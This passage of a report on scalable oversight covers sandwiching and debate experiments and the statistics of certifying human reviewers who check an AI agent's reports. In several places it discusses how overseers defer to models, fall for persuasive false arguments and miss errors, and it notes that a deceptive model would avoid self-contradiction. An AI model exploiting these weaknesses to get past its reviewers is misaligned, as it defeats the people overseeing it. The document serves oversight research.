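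The design has two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts question, prompt or retrain the model until they are convinced that it does the task well. The experts then compare its performance with that of a model they supervised themselves. In the outer loop, researchers change the oversight method and rerun the inner loop until they can judge how often the method fails and how much harm its failures would do. They want a method that works the first time they run the inner loop, because people overseeing a model that outperforms every expert would have no outer loop to reveal their mistakes.

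*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) used the same three roles for software requirements. Its system asks a non-expert a series of small multiple-choice questions about the website they want, then writes the specification. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the specifications met 55% of the intended requirements, compared with 36% after ordinary conversation. But another language model played the user in these tests, so the results are weak evidence about what people can do.

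### What the score has to beat

A sandwiching experiment tests a person working with some form of help. To interpret the score, we need to know how well the person does alone, how well the model does alone, and how well someone would do by accepting every answer the model gives.

If the model gives one fixed answer to each question, the last two scores are the same. They can differ in a conversation, where the model's answer may depend on how the person asks. Testers should also prompt the model well, since better prompting alone can raise its score by several points.

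A reviewer who catches errors can still be less accurate than a policy of accepting every answer. Suppose a reviewer, with help, rejects 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If the model is right 75% of the time, the reviewer's verdicts are right 77.5% of the time, slightly better than accepting everything. If the model improves to 95%, the same reviewer scores 87.5%, while accepting everything scores 95%. The reviewer is as able as before and still catches errors that accepting everything would miss.

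*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Because current models usually answer truthfully, OpenTrust would score higher than most real protocols with weak judges, even though it involves no oversight. In the paper's experiments, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to defend on school maths problems, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time.

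Blind trust can't raise a judge's score on one proposed measure. The model generates an argument for the true answer and, separately, one for a false answer, and the experimenter records the probability the judge gives each answer after reading the argument for it. The score is the log of the true answer's probability minus the log of the false answer's, so a judge who fully believes both arguments scores zero. If the judge gives the true answer 0.8 and the false one 0.6, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29.

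### The first demonstration

Bowman and colleagues tested a simple form of help by letting people chat freely with an AI assistant. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers school, university and professional subjects. The other answered questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, with only five minutes per question. Each question had four options, and answer keys replaced the experts.

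| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting tested | 66% | 67% |
| Person with model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People with the assistant did about ten points better than the model at its best. The experiment was small, with five people per task and 100 questions in each condition. The results leave out one person from each group who scored well enough alone (84% and 89%) not to need the model's knowledge. Unlike real overseers, participants saw the correct answer after each question, though their accuracy barely improved over the experiment.

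Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the conversations in *Confirmation Bias*. On the exam questions, people sent the model more messages when they ended up wrong (5.6 on average) than when they ended up right (4.5). People may ask more about hard questions, but the pattern also fits a strategy of answering what they know and accepting the model's answers to the rest with little scrutiny.

A rough calculation shows that this strategy alone could produce a score close to the participants' 75%. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 57% alone. If they instead accepted the model's answer whenever they didn't know, and the model was right on 57% of those questions, they would score 76%. This doesn't prove that the participants used the strategy, but they could have reached their score without any skill at spotting the model's errors. The advantage would also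 shrink as models came to know everything their overseers know.

The reading task shows no such pattern. Participants often asked the model for a quotation supporting its answer and then looked for it in the story. This resembles the checks in the company's protocol and doesn't depend on already knowing the answer.

### When help didn't beat deference

Recchia and colleagues ran two studies using two-option questions about law, medicine or surgery, and the invented language Lojban. Few participants could answer the questions alone. Participants knew that the AI was right most of the time but not always, and it was right on 75% of the questions.

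In the first study, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. They gave a first answer, talked to GPT-3.5, and then answered again. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but this was still below the 75% they would have scored by accepting the model's original answers.

Each person faced one question on which the model's original answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 (38%) got that question right. Given the overall score, they must also have rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. In 20 of the 72 catches, however, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. Recchia and colleagues credited 40 of the 72 catches to the participants' questioning, usually because it exposed contradictions. Counting only those, people caught about one error in five.

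Reading both arguments didn't significantly improve overall accuracy, which was 73% with the arguments and 69% without. It did improve accuracy when the model was wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. Offering a bonus for good questioning made no clear difference.

The second study gave people more time and better resources. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions, spending about 20 minutes searching the web on each one. They all saw GPT-4's preferred answer and its reasoning, a setup called open consultancy. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. People with the list scored 73% and those without it scored 74%, which was not a significant difference.

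Recchia and colleagues suggest three reasons. The list gave people more to read and may have distracted them from their own lines of enquiry. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions would help a non-expert. And 20 minutes may be too short to learn enough surgery or contract law to use even a good suggestion. In the first wave of 67 people, those with the list did slightly worse than the others. That difference disappeared in the second wave, when participants earned $15 for each correct answer and could decide when to stop searching.

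Ten more people searched the web without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main study.

### Confirmation bias

Participants in the second study became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. A long answer contains many claims, and someone who confirms a few true ones may trust a conclusion that rests on a false one.

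The research helped somewhat, because confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. It's unclear how much harm the bias did. If seeing the AI's answer had seriously misled people, the ten who never saw one might have scored higher on average, and they didn't. But ten people are too few to settle this, and the AI's answer could have helped on some questions while misleading people on others.

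The bias could be a problem even in protocols that hide the model's answer, because a reviewer who knows that 95% of the agent's reports are true already expects the next one to be true. Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a protocol still works when the judge starts out believing the model.

### People as debate judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, reports five experiments with 507 people in total. Participants chose between two statements about a technology such as supersonic aircraft. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement, and chose again.

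The main result comes from 92 of these people, whose accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate; 19 corrected a wrong answer and 4 abandoned a right one. In two other experiments, people also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone, and their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 percentage points. Across all three groups, 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. This is encouraging, but people still chose the false statement about four times in ten after reading the debate.

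When a single model argued for an assigned answer and participants could question it, their accuracy went from 51% to 49%, but their confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

The researchers had also asked what people believed about each technology in general, for example whether supersonic aircraft have ever existed. Among the 92, those who started with the right general belief went from 62% to 70% on the specific question, while those who started with the wrong one went from 20% to 44%. The debate helped the second group more, but final scores alone would make the first group look like far better judges. An examiner who doesn't record prior beliefs could therefore certify someone for already holding the right belief.

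Another experiment tested whether the benefit carries over to a related question. After reading a debate, 89 people answered a different question about the same technology, and 58.4% got it right, compared with 50.6% on the original question before reading it. The paper describes this as transfer, but the result was not significantly better than guessing, and its confidence interval of 49% to 67% is compatible with both full transfer and none.

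AI judges responded less consistently. With no belief planted in their instructions, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%. An examiner can't assume that a test tried out on AI judges will work the same way on people.

### Dividing the work

Help works best when the person and the model have different strengths, which researchers call complementarity. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review of 106 experiments, as summarised by Recchia and colleagues, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to do better when the person was more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate, as will often be the case in oversight of advanced models.

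The company could give each report to either the reviewer or an AI checker, whichever is more reliable on that kind of report, instead of having them work on every report together. The reviewer's certificate would then need to cover only the reports they receive. These may be harder than average, so a test on a random sample of all reports could overstate the reviewer's reliability.

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes dividing the work among specialists, none of whom could answer the whole question. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can often tell that it isn't heart disease. Yin and colleagues suggest engineers could do the same when debugging, by confirming that a fault did not start in their own component.

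Suppose the agent always blames one of four components. For each report, the company picks one of the four at random and asks its specialist whether the fault lies there. A yes settles the question, while a no rules out one option. Among the reports where the specialist answered no, a correct conclusion never names the ruled-out component, and a wrong one names it a third of the time. Each conclusion that names it therefore stands for about three wrong ones. In general, with K options, if a share q of the conclusions avoid the ruled-out option, then

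estimated accuracy = 1 − (K − 1)(1 − q).

If the agent avoids the ruled-out component 92% of the time, its accuracy is about 76%. The company needs about 363 exclusions to estimate this accuracy as precisely as it could with 100 full answers. The number of exclusions needed to replace one full answer rises steeply with more options and a weaker model. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, it is about 71.

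The same formula can score a person who picks among the options, so an examiner could estimate an overseer's average accuracy without a complete answer key. But Yin and colleagues generated the specialists' answers from existing keys, so their specialists never made mistakes. Real specialists would make some, and the formula multiplies the effect of their mistakes too. Each specialist would also need a certificate, but only for recognising faults in one component, which is easier to test.

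### From a group average to one person

None of these studies tested any one person enough to certify them. In the debate experiments, each person judged one debate. In the first of Recchia and colleagues' studies, each person saw one wrong answer from the model, so an individual's catch rate was either 0% or 100%. In the second, each person saw twelve wrong answers.

Even with 48 questions, the second study shows little difference between individuals who saw the AI's answer. Their scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 6 points, and chance alone could produce up to about 6. The standard deviation was 12 points among the ten people who saw no AI answer. Perhaps people who saw the AI's answer mostly followed it, and so made the same mistakes. If so, a test that reports only overall accuracy could give a careful reviewer and a passive one the same score.

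For the storage engine, the company could test a candidate like this:

1. The three engineers prepare checks based on past faults whose causes they have confirmed, with sound evidence in some and flawed evidence in others. They divide the checks at random into two sets.
2. The candidate does one set alone, which shows how much they already know.
3. On the other set, the candidate gives a first verdict, then works with the AI model under normal working conditions and gives a final one.
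4. On flawed items, the examiner instructs the agent to defend its evidence as persuasively as it can.
5. The candidate gets no feedback until the test is over.
6. The engineers grade the final verdicts and read the conversations to see whether the candidate rejected flawed evidence for a valid reason.

As in an unassisted test, the examiner should score flawed and sound items separately. A candidate who can't tell them apart will reject roughly equal shares of both. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, people rejected 38% of flawed items and about 18% of sound ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. To meet the company's pass mark of 0.974, a candidate would have to reject at least 97.4% of flawed items and no more than 2.6% of sound ones.

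A candidate who does very well alone is worth hiring, but their assisted score wouldn't show how they would do on faults they don't understand. Bowman and colleagues dropped two such people because they no longer fitted the experiment. Such candidates need harder items, or a certificate limited to the material they can check themselves.

### Tasks that nobody can grade

Sandwiching depends on experts who can grade the result, so it cannot test overseers on tasks that nobody can grade. Tasks with known answers may be easier to oversee in ways that are hard to notice. They tend to have textbooks and settled methods, and models have often trained on similar material. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge this about their own multiple-choice questions, a common format on the web.

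The ways people catch errors may not carry over either. Many successful participants in Recchia and colleagues' first study relied on the model contradicting itself. A model with consistent but false beliefs, or one good at deceiving people, wouldn't contradict itself.

One reply is to vary the gap in ability between the person and the model. Researchers can repeat a test with harder questions and stronger models to see whether people still catch errors. If the catch rate stays level as the gap widens, it's more reasonable to expect it to hold at a slightly wider gap. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend tracking such trends, but warn that the trends guarantee nothing about superhuman models and that some protocols may work only where the truth is available.

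Examiners can also make the test harder than the job. Bowman and colleagues point out that debate gives even a normally honest model an incentive to argue for false answers, so people face skilled persuasion while an expert can still correct them. The difficulty depends on the model, since a current model that lies on instruction may be easier to catch than a future one that lies for its own reasons.

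A third option is to grade the parts of a task when nobody can grade the whole. In the company's protocol, the reviewer only has to check a piece of evidence against the records. An examiner can test that skill even if nobody knows whether the report's conclusion is true. The guarantee then depends more on the false-pass bound. This reply relies the least of the three on extrapolating from easier tasks, but it works only where such checks exist. If the three engineers can't design one for a new kind of storage fault, the certificate should exclude reports about it.

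## Setting the test length and pass mark, and using the result in the guarantee

Suppose a candidate gets 49 of 50 test items right. The score of 0.98 is above the company's pass mark of 0.974, but the candidate's true reliability may be below it. Someone with a reliability of 0.95 would get at least 49 right 28% of the time.

The guarantee must use a lower confidence bound, a figure that the candidate's reliability is unlikely to fall below. The 95% bound is the reliability at which a score at least as good as the candidate's would occur only 5% of the time. For a score of 49 out of 50, the bound is 0.909. A reviewer with that reliability might reject 32% of true reports over four checks. If the company used the score itself, 0.98, it would expect to reject no more than 8%.

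*READY or Not* applies the same rule to AI agents that work with human review. In one comparison, it required a success rate of 76% on 375 held-out cases. A system using the model GLM-5.2 had an estimated rate of 76.2%, but the lower bound on that rate was 72.5%, so the system did not qualify.

### The zero-error rule

The simplest test allows no mistakes. A candidate with reliability p gets n independent items right with probability pⁿ. If that probability is at most α, a flawless result supports a reliability of at least p with confidence 1 − α:

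pⁿ ≤ α, so n ≥ log α ÷ log p.

We set α = 5%. The false-acceptance target requires a reliability of 0.855, which an overseer can demonstrate by getting 20 out of 20 items right, since 0.855²⁰ is 4.4%. The false-rejection target requires a reliability of 0.974, which takes 114 out of 114.

NASA uses this rule for people who inspect critical spacecraft parts for cracks. *NASA NDE Fracture Critical Detectable Flaw Sizes History and Methodology* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2023) explains that an inspector who finds 29 out of 29 flaws of the same size has shown, with 95% confidence, a detection rate of at least 90% for flaws of that size. The test also includes unflawed specimens to measure false alarms.

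In *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration*, Koshti, Parker and colleagues (2021) suggest limiting false alarms to 1%, with 95% confidence. Under the zero-error rule, showing this would take 299 unflawed items with no false alarms. The guidebook's method needs only 40 to 60 because its instruments produce a measured signal, and engineers can model how that signal varies. A reviewer's verdict is only a pass or a fail, so the company can't use this method.

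The error bars that AI evaluations usually report would be misleading here. Their width depends on the square root of s(1 − s)/n, where s is the score and n is the number of questions, so it shrinks to zero when the score is perfect. A candidate who answered 20 out of 20 questions correctly would seem certain never to err. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows this happening on a real 20-question benchmark. Even with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time in the paper's simulations.

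Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact Clopper–Pearson interval too cautious and recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead. If an overseer makes no errors on a 20-item test, the one-sided lower bounds on reliability are 0.881 (Wilson), 0.867 (Bayesian, assuming all reliabilities are equally likely before the test) and 0.861 (exact, the same bound the zero-error rule gives).

The company should still use the exact bound. The simulations average over test-takers of every ability, but a certification rule has to limit the error for each candidate. Someone with a reliability of 0.88 would get 20 out of 20 about 7.8% of the time, and the Wilson bound would then be too high. The exact bound is too high at most 5% of the time, whoever takes the test.

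### What strict tests cost good candidates

A reviewer with a true reliability of 0.98 is good enough for both targets but will often fail a test that allows no errors. Allowing some errors makes this less likely, but the test then has to be longer.

| Errors allowed | Items to support 0.855 | Chance that a 0.98 reviewer passes | Items to support 0.974 | Chance that a 0.98 reviewer passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
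| 0 | 20 | 67% | 114 | 10% |
| 1 | 31 | 87% | 181 | 12% |
| 2 | 42 | 95% | 240 | 14% |

For the lower mark, 22 more items remove most of the problem. For the higher mark, extra items barely help because 0.974 and 0.98 are close. A test that a 0.98 reviewer would pass 80% of the time needs roughly 4,000 items.

A very short test can be too harsh and still give only weak evidence of competence. In *Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations*, Birdsong, Howell and colleagues (2006) criticised a ten-slide US test for people who read cervical smears. Missing one high-grade abnormality was enough to fail, yet even a perfect score supports a reliability of only 0.741.

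Slides with the same official answer also differed in difficulty. In a workshop that Birdsong and colleagues describe, 67% of participants gave the official answer for one low-grade slide, compared with 92% and 94% for two others. A candidate's result therefore depended partly on which slides they got.

Since the test already scores flawed and sound items separately, the company can require 0.855 on flawed items and 0.974 on sound ones, instead of 0.974 on both. It then needs only 20 flawed items, which are harder to make than sound ones.

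Reviewers must still answer all 114 sound items correctly. If the company can tolerate rejecting 20% of true reports, the required accuracy on sound items falls to 0.946 and the test shrinks to 54 items, which a reviewer with an accuracy of 0.98 passes 34% of the time. The company could also let reviewers start work with less evidence about their false rejections, and reinvestigate every report they reject. This would take engineers' time but wouldn't let more false reports through.

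NASA avoids testing most inspectors individually by designing parts around flaws large enough for nearly all trained inspectors to find. The flaws were meant to be large enough that 95% of inspectors would achieve the 90% detection rate. But the original 1970s study tested only five to seven inspectors per method, and Parker and colleagues found its estimates too optimistic when they reanalysed the data. The company could also make its checks so easy that almost any trained reviewer would qualify, but it would have to test enough reviewers to confirm that they were that easy.

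### Stopping when the result is clear

An examiner might start with 20 items, extend the test to 31 if the candidate makes one error, and extend it to 42 after a second. Each of these tests is valid if the examiner chooses it in advance, but extending the test this way gives the candidate up to three chances to pass. A candidate whose true accuracy is just below 0.855 would then pass about 8.6% of the time instead of at most 5%.

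A sequential test allows the examiner to check the result after every answer without raising the error rate. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the method, originally for quality control in manufacturing. For the company's flawed items, it could work like this:

1. The candidate starts with a value of 1.
2. A right answer multiplies the value by 0.98 ÷ 0.855, or about 1.15. A wrong answer multiplies it by 0.02 ÷ 0.145, or about 0.14. Each factor is how much likelier that answer is from a 0.98 reviewer than from a 0.855 reviewer.
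3. The candidate passes if the value reaches 20 and fails if it drops to 0.1.

The gambler's argument behind the soundness theorem applies here too. For a candidate at or below 0.855, the value can't grow on average, so it reaches 20 at most 5% of the time. For a reviewer at 0.98, it drops to 0.1 at most 10% of the time. Someone who makes no mistakes passes after 22 items, and someone who makes one mistake passes after 38. A reviewer at 0.98 needs about 30 items on average, while a fixed test they would pass about as often needs 42.

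The method reduces the number of items needed, but 0.974 and 0.98 are still hard to tell apart. A similar test for the higher mark would need about 3,200 items on average for a reviewer at 0.98.

The US nursing licence exam also varies in length. According to *NCLEX Exam* (2013), a video from NCSBN, the organisation behind the exam, the computer usually ends the test once it can place a candidate clearly above or below the passing standard with 95% certainty. Chen (2026) explains in *NCLEX-RN Passing Score 2026* that the exam also adapts its difficulty, using questions that the candidate has about an even chance of answering correctly. The company shouldn't copy the adaptive difficulty, because it needs to know how often a reviewer is right on ordinary work, and a test of unusually hard or easy items would not measure this directly.

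### Expert-judged pass marks

Many professional exams base their pass marks on expert judgement. In the Angoff method, each panel member imagines a barely competent candidate and estimates the chance that this person would answer each item correctly. The pass mark is the sum of these estimates, averaged over the panel. Chen reports that the nursing exam uses a modified version and that its standard is reviewed every three years, most recently in September 2025.

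Such a panel estimates what a borderline practitioner can do, which may differ from what a protocol needs. Suppose a panel sets the pass mark at 44 out of 50 on the company's flawed items. A candidate who just passes has a lower bound of 0.777. With four checks, the company could then guarantee only that false acceptance stays below about 2.1%, twice its target.

Round-number pass marks have the same problem. *Implementation of p16/Ki67 dual stain cytology in a Danish routine screening laboratory* describes a one-day training course for a new cell-staining test. The course ended with a 40-slide exam and a pass mark of 90%. The bound for 36 out of 40 is 0.786, which may be adequate for a course like this but wouldn't support a claim of 90% reliability.

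The company should therefore derive its mark from the protocol. Expert judgement can still help check whether anyone can reach that mark. If experienced engineers expect a competent reviewer to get 90% of sound items right, a mark of 0.974 will exclude nearly everyone, and the company should change the protocol before testing anyone. An expert-judged mark may be the only one available for protocols without a formula linking the judge's errors to the final guarantee, such as most forms of debate. Passing then shows that someone met a professional standard, but not that the protocol is safe with them as its judge.

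### From the test result to the guarantee

Suppose the company certifies only candidates who get all 20 flawed items right. Choose any candidate and any false report before the test. The chance that this candidate earns a certificate and then accepts this report is at most the larger of δ and α. The proof takes two lines:

- If the candidate's reliability is at least 0.855, they accept the report with probability at most δ.
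- If their reliability is below 0.855, they earn the certificate with probability at most α.

With δ = 1% and α = 5%, the combined bound is 5%, which exceeds the company's 1% target, so a test at 95% confidence isn't enough. Requiring 30 correct answers out of 30 would be enough, because it lowers α to 1%. A reviewer with 98% accuracy would pass that longer test 55% of the time.

The bound is usually pessimistic because it assumes that a weak reviewer who passes the test will always accept the false report. In the company's model, a reviewer with a reliability of 0.80 passes the 20-item test 1.2% of the time and would then accept at most 1.7% of false reports. The bound is still useful because it also covers reviewers whose mistakes tend to occur together, such as someone who wrongly marks all four checks as passed once they trust a report.

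A wrong certificate affects every report that the person reviews. With a properly certified reviewer, the company expects at most 0.5 false acceptances per 1,000 reports, 50 of which are false. With a reviewer at 0.80, the limit rises to 0.84 and stays there for as long as that person keeps the job. The weak candidates most likely to pass are those just below the mark, who do the least harm. Someone at 0.85 passes 3.9% of the time but accepts at most 1.05% of false reports.

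The company could instead choose the number of checks to suit each person's score. A candidate who gets 19 of 20 flawed items right has a bound of 0.784, which is too low for four checks but high enough for five. The combined bound then becomes δ + α, or 6%, because the same candidate could get too high a bound on one test and a valid one on another. Zhang and colleagues require c to be fixed before a review begins, so the company can't raise it partway through when the reviewer seems to be doing well.

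Other guarantees that depend on human review can use a lower bound in the same way. *READY or Not* assumed that reviewers would correctly resolve 90% of the cases sent to them, and calculated the minimum rate each system needed to still qualify. This was 66% for a system using GPT-5.5 and 89% for one using GPT-5.6-Luna. If reviewers correctly resolved 46 of 50 test cases, their score of 92% would be above both minimums, but their lower bound of 83% would be above only the 66% minimum.

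### Base rates and retakes

The 5% error rate is the chance that a weak candidate passes. The chance that someone who passed is weak is a different figure, because it also depends on who applies.

Suppose 30% of candidates have a reliability of 0.98 and 70% have 0.80. If passing requires a perfect score on 20 items, then out of 1,000 candidates, about 200 of the 300 strong ones pass, along with about 8 of the 700 weak ones. Weak candidates make up 3.9% of those who pass. If only 5% of candidates were strong, weak candidates would make up 25% of those who pass the same test. Screening candidates before the test therefore makes a certificate more trustworthy, as long as it raises the share of strong candidates who take the test.

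Retakes make it easier for weak candidates to pass. If candidates can try five times, with new items each time, a 0.80 candidate's chance of passing rises from 1.2% to 5.6%. In the first group of applicants, weak candidates would then make up about 12% of those who pass. A candidate just below 0.855 would have a 20% chance of passing at least once, so the company could no longer claim 95% confidence.

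Banning retakes would exclude many good people. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, reported that experienced, certified inspectors rarely had a first-attempt pass rate above 50% on tests that simulated field inspections. It is fairer to divide α among the permitted attempts. With five attempts at 1% each, a candidate must complete 30 items without an error to pass each test. A 0.98 reviewer then passes within five attempts 98% of the time, while a 0.80 candidate does so 0.6% of the time. The company has to set the number of attempts in advance and count every one.

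The examiner also has to decide in advance how to handle faulty items. Birdsong and colleagues argue that candidates shouldn't lose marks over a slide that turns out to be unreliable. But if the examiner rechecks only the items a candidate got wrong, the corrections can only raise the score. The examiner should therefore recheck every item, without knowing how the candidate answered it. *READY or Not* applies a similar rule to AI systems, requiring anyone who changes a system's review policy after seeing the test results to test the system again on new cases.

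### Independent items, drawn from the work

These figures assume the items are independent. Suppose the 20 items are four checks from each of five reports, and a reviewer who understands a report gets all four right while one who doesn't gets all four wrong. The test then has only five independent items, and a perfect score supports a lower bound of 0.549 instead of 0.861. Bowyer and colleagues found that even error bars adjusted for such clusters were unreliable in small samples. The simplest solution is to take one item from each report.

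Giving the same item twice doesn't help either. According to AFGROW, an engineering resource on crack growth, inspecting one crack repeatedly gives information about that crack but not about how detection varies between cracks.

The items must also be a random sample of the work the certificate covers. NASA's early analysis grouped cracks of very different depths, from 0.017 to 0.178 inches in one case, and credited inspectors with finding the smallest size in the group. Inspectors' success on the easy cracks hid how often they missed the difficult ones. A reviewer who is weak on restart errors could pass in the same way. If five of the company's 20 items are restart errors, a reviewer who catches only 60% of them but makes no mistakes on the other 15 items passes 7.8% of the time.

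Even a random sample measures only average reliability, which Zhang and colleagues do not accept as evidence for c. A certificate based on such a sample therefore supports the guarantee only while the agent's evidence resembles the test items.

An agent might concentrate on one type of error, so the company needs enough test items for each type. If there are eight types and a reviewer must catch all 20 flawed items of each, the test has 160 flawed items, and a reviewer who catches 98% of flaws passes only 4% of the time. Allowing up to two misses in 42 items per type raises that to 65% but requires 336 flawed items.

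## Testing whether an overseer's confidence matches their accuracy

The tests described so far score a reviewer's verdicts but not how sure the reviewer was. That is enough for the company's protocol, in which a check either passes or fails. But some protocols also rely on the reviewer's confidence, and a certificate for those has to cover whether that confidence matches the reviewer's accuracy.

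In an escalation protocol, the reviewer decides the cases they are sure of and sends the rest to someone more expert. A protocol may also have a judge report a probability instead of a verdict, as in the experiments of Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues.

Other protocols give more weight to confident verdicts. Suppose one reviewer is 99% sure that a report is true, and two others are each 80% sure that it's false. If they err independently and the report was equally likely to be true or false beforehand, there is an 86% chance that it's true. But if the first reviewer is right only 70% of the time when they claim to be 99% sure, the chance is 13%.

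### Calibration and resolution

A reviewer is calibrated if their stated confidence matches their accuracy. For example, 80% of the verdicts they are "80% sure" of should be right. Resolution is how well their confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. A reviewer can be calibrated but have poor resolution, or have good resolution but be poorly calibrated.

Three invented reviewers, Nora, Omar and Petra, each judge 100 items and get 80 right. The last column of the table shows how many mistakes remain after each reviewer escalates the 40 items they are least sure of to an expert who is always right.

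| Reviewer | Stated confidence | Right verdicts | Brier score | Log penalty | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 80% on all 100 | 80 | 0.160 | 0.500 | 12 |
| Omar | 95% on 60, 57.5% on 40 | 57 and 23 | 0.126 | 0.392 | 3 |
| Petra | 99% on 60, 90% on 40 | 57 and 23 | 0.169 | 0.560 | 3 |

Nora and Omar are both perfectly calibrated, but only Omar's confidence helps decide which items to escalate. His 40 unsure items contain 17 of his 20 mistakes, so escalating them to an expert leaves 3. Nora is equally sure of everything, so she can only pick 40 items at random, which leaves 12 mistakes on average. If the expert got 10% of the escalated items wrong, each total would rise by four.

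Petra is overconfident, but her confidence distinguishes her correct verdicts from her mistakes as well as Omar's does. She is therefore as useful as Omar if the company escalates each reviewer's 40 least confident verdicts. If it instead escalates every verdict with confidence below 85%, it escalates none of Petra's, and all 20 of her mistakes remain. A fixed cut-off therefore requires reviewers whose confidence is calibrated, unless the company uses each reviewer's test results to set a separate cut-off for them.

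Researchers often measure resolution by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that an overseer was more confident in a randomly chosen right verdict than in a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The AUC is 0.5 for Nora, which is no better than chance, and 0.78 for both Omar and Petra.

### Scores that reward honest reports

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right verdict counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The logarithmic score uses the logarithm of the probability the reviewer gave to what turned out to be true. The table shows the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so lower is better for both scores.

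Both scores reward honesty. Suppose a reviewer believes that a verdict is right with probability p but reports r. Their expected Brier score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when r = p. A reviewer who is 70% sure expects a score of 0.21 if they report 70%, 0.25 if they report 50%, and 0.30 if they report 100%. The expected logarithmic score is also best when r = p.

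Penalizing reviewers by the absolute difference between their stated confidence and the outcome (1 if they are right, 0 if wrong), instead of the squared difference, rewards exaggeration. A reviewer who is 70% sure would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%.

The logarithmic penalty is infinite when someone claims certainty and is wrong, so one careless "100%" would ruin the score for a whole test. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use Brier scores in practice to avoid this.

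Neither score guarantees honesty if the reviewer cares about something other than the score itself. If only the top scorer earns a bonus, a reviewer may risk reporting more confidence than they have. If a manager counts escalations against them, they may claim certainty to avoid escalating.

A single score also mixes calibration with resolution. The Brier score equals p(1 − p), where p is now the overall share of right verdicts, plus a penalty for poor calibration and minus a term for resolution. For all three reviewers, p(1 − p) is 0.160. Resolution lowers Omar's and Petra's scores by 0.034 each, but overconfidence raises Petra's by 0.043. An examiner who compared only Brier scores would prefer Nora to Petra, even though Petra is far more useful for escalation.

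### Certifying a reviewer who can escalate

A reviewer who falls short of the company's pass mark of 97.4% could be helped by escalating the checks they are unsure about to senior engineers. Suppose a reviewer gets 95% of checks right. They say they are unsure about one check in ten, and those checks contain four fifths of their mistakes. If senior engineers get every escalated check right, only 1% of all checks still go wrong. But with four checks per report, about a third of true reports would reach the senior engineers at least once.

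The company can test the reviewer and the escalation rule together. An item counts as correct if the reviewer either gives the right verdict or escalates it, and the zero-error rule applies as before. The test has to limit the number of escalations, because a candidate who escalated everything would get a perfect score. This approach doesn't require the candidate's percentages to be accurate. A protocol that uses the percentages themselves needs a fuller test:

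1. The examiner prepares new known-answer items that are about as difficult as the job. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, so a harder test could make a well-calibrated reviewer look overconfident.
2. After each verdict, the candidate states how likely it is to be right, choosing from 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%. The scale stays above 50% because anyone who thinks their verdict is probably wrong should give the opposite one.
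3. The examiner explains the scale and the scoring rule beforehand and lets the candidate practise on other items.
4. If reviewers use an AI assistant on the job, the candidate states their confidence both before and after using it.
5. As in the assisted test, the candidate gets no feedback until the end.
6. The examiner compares stated confidence with accuracy at each level, and counts the mistakes that would remain after escalation.

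The examiner needs enough answers at each confidence level to estimate the candidate's accuracy at that level. Estimating it to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 95 answers at the 55% level, 72 at 75% and 49 at 85%. At the 95% level, ten points is too coarse, and getting within five takes about 73 answers. The examiner can't choose how often a candidate uses each level. A candidate who says "95%" on a quarter of items would need about 290 items to give 73 such answers.

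Using only two confidence levels, "sure" and "unsure", shortens the test. A candidate can show that their sure verdicts are right at least 95% of the time by getting 59 out of 59 right. Someone who is sure of 60% of their verdicts would reach 59 sure verdicts after about 100 items.

Resolution is hard to measure in very good reviewers because it compares their confidence when they are right with their confidence when they are wrong, and they are rarely wrong. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) had to exclude 64 of the 146 people in its no-AI group from its resolution analysis because they got everything right or everything wrong. A reviewer who is right 98% of the time makes about 20 mistakes in 1,000 items. Harder items would produce mistakes sooner, but reviewers' confidence on those items may not match their confidence on the items they see at work.

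### Whether training helps

Calibration training usually combines practice questions with feedback. The feedback may include a graph of how often the person was right at each confidence level. In *Thinking without knowing*, an experimenter spent about a minute explaining each person's graph. Someone who was right on only 85% of their "100%" answers would learn to answer "100%" less often.

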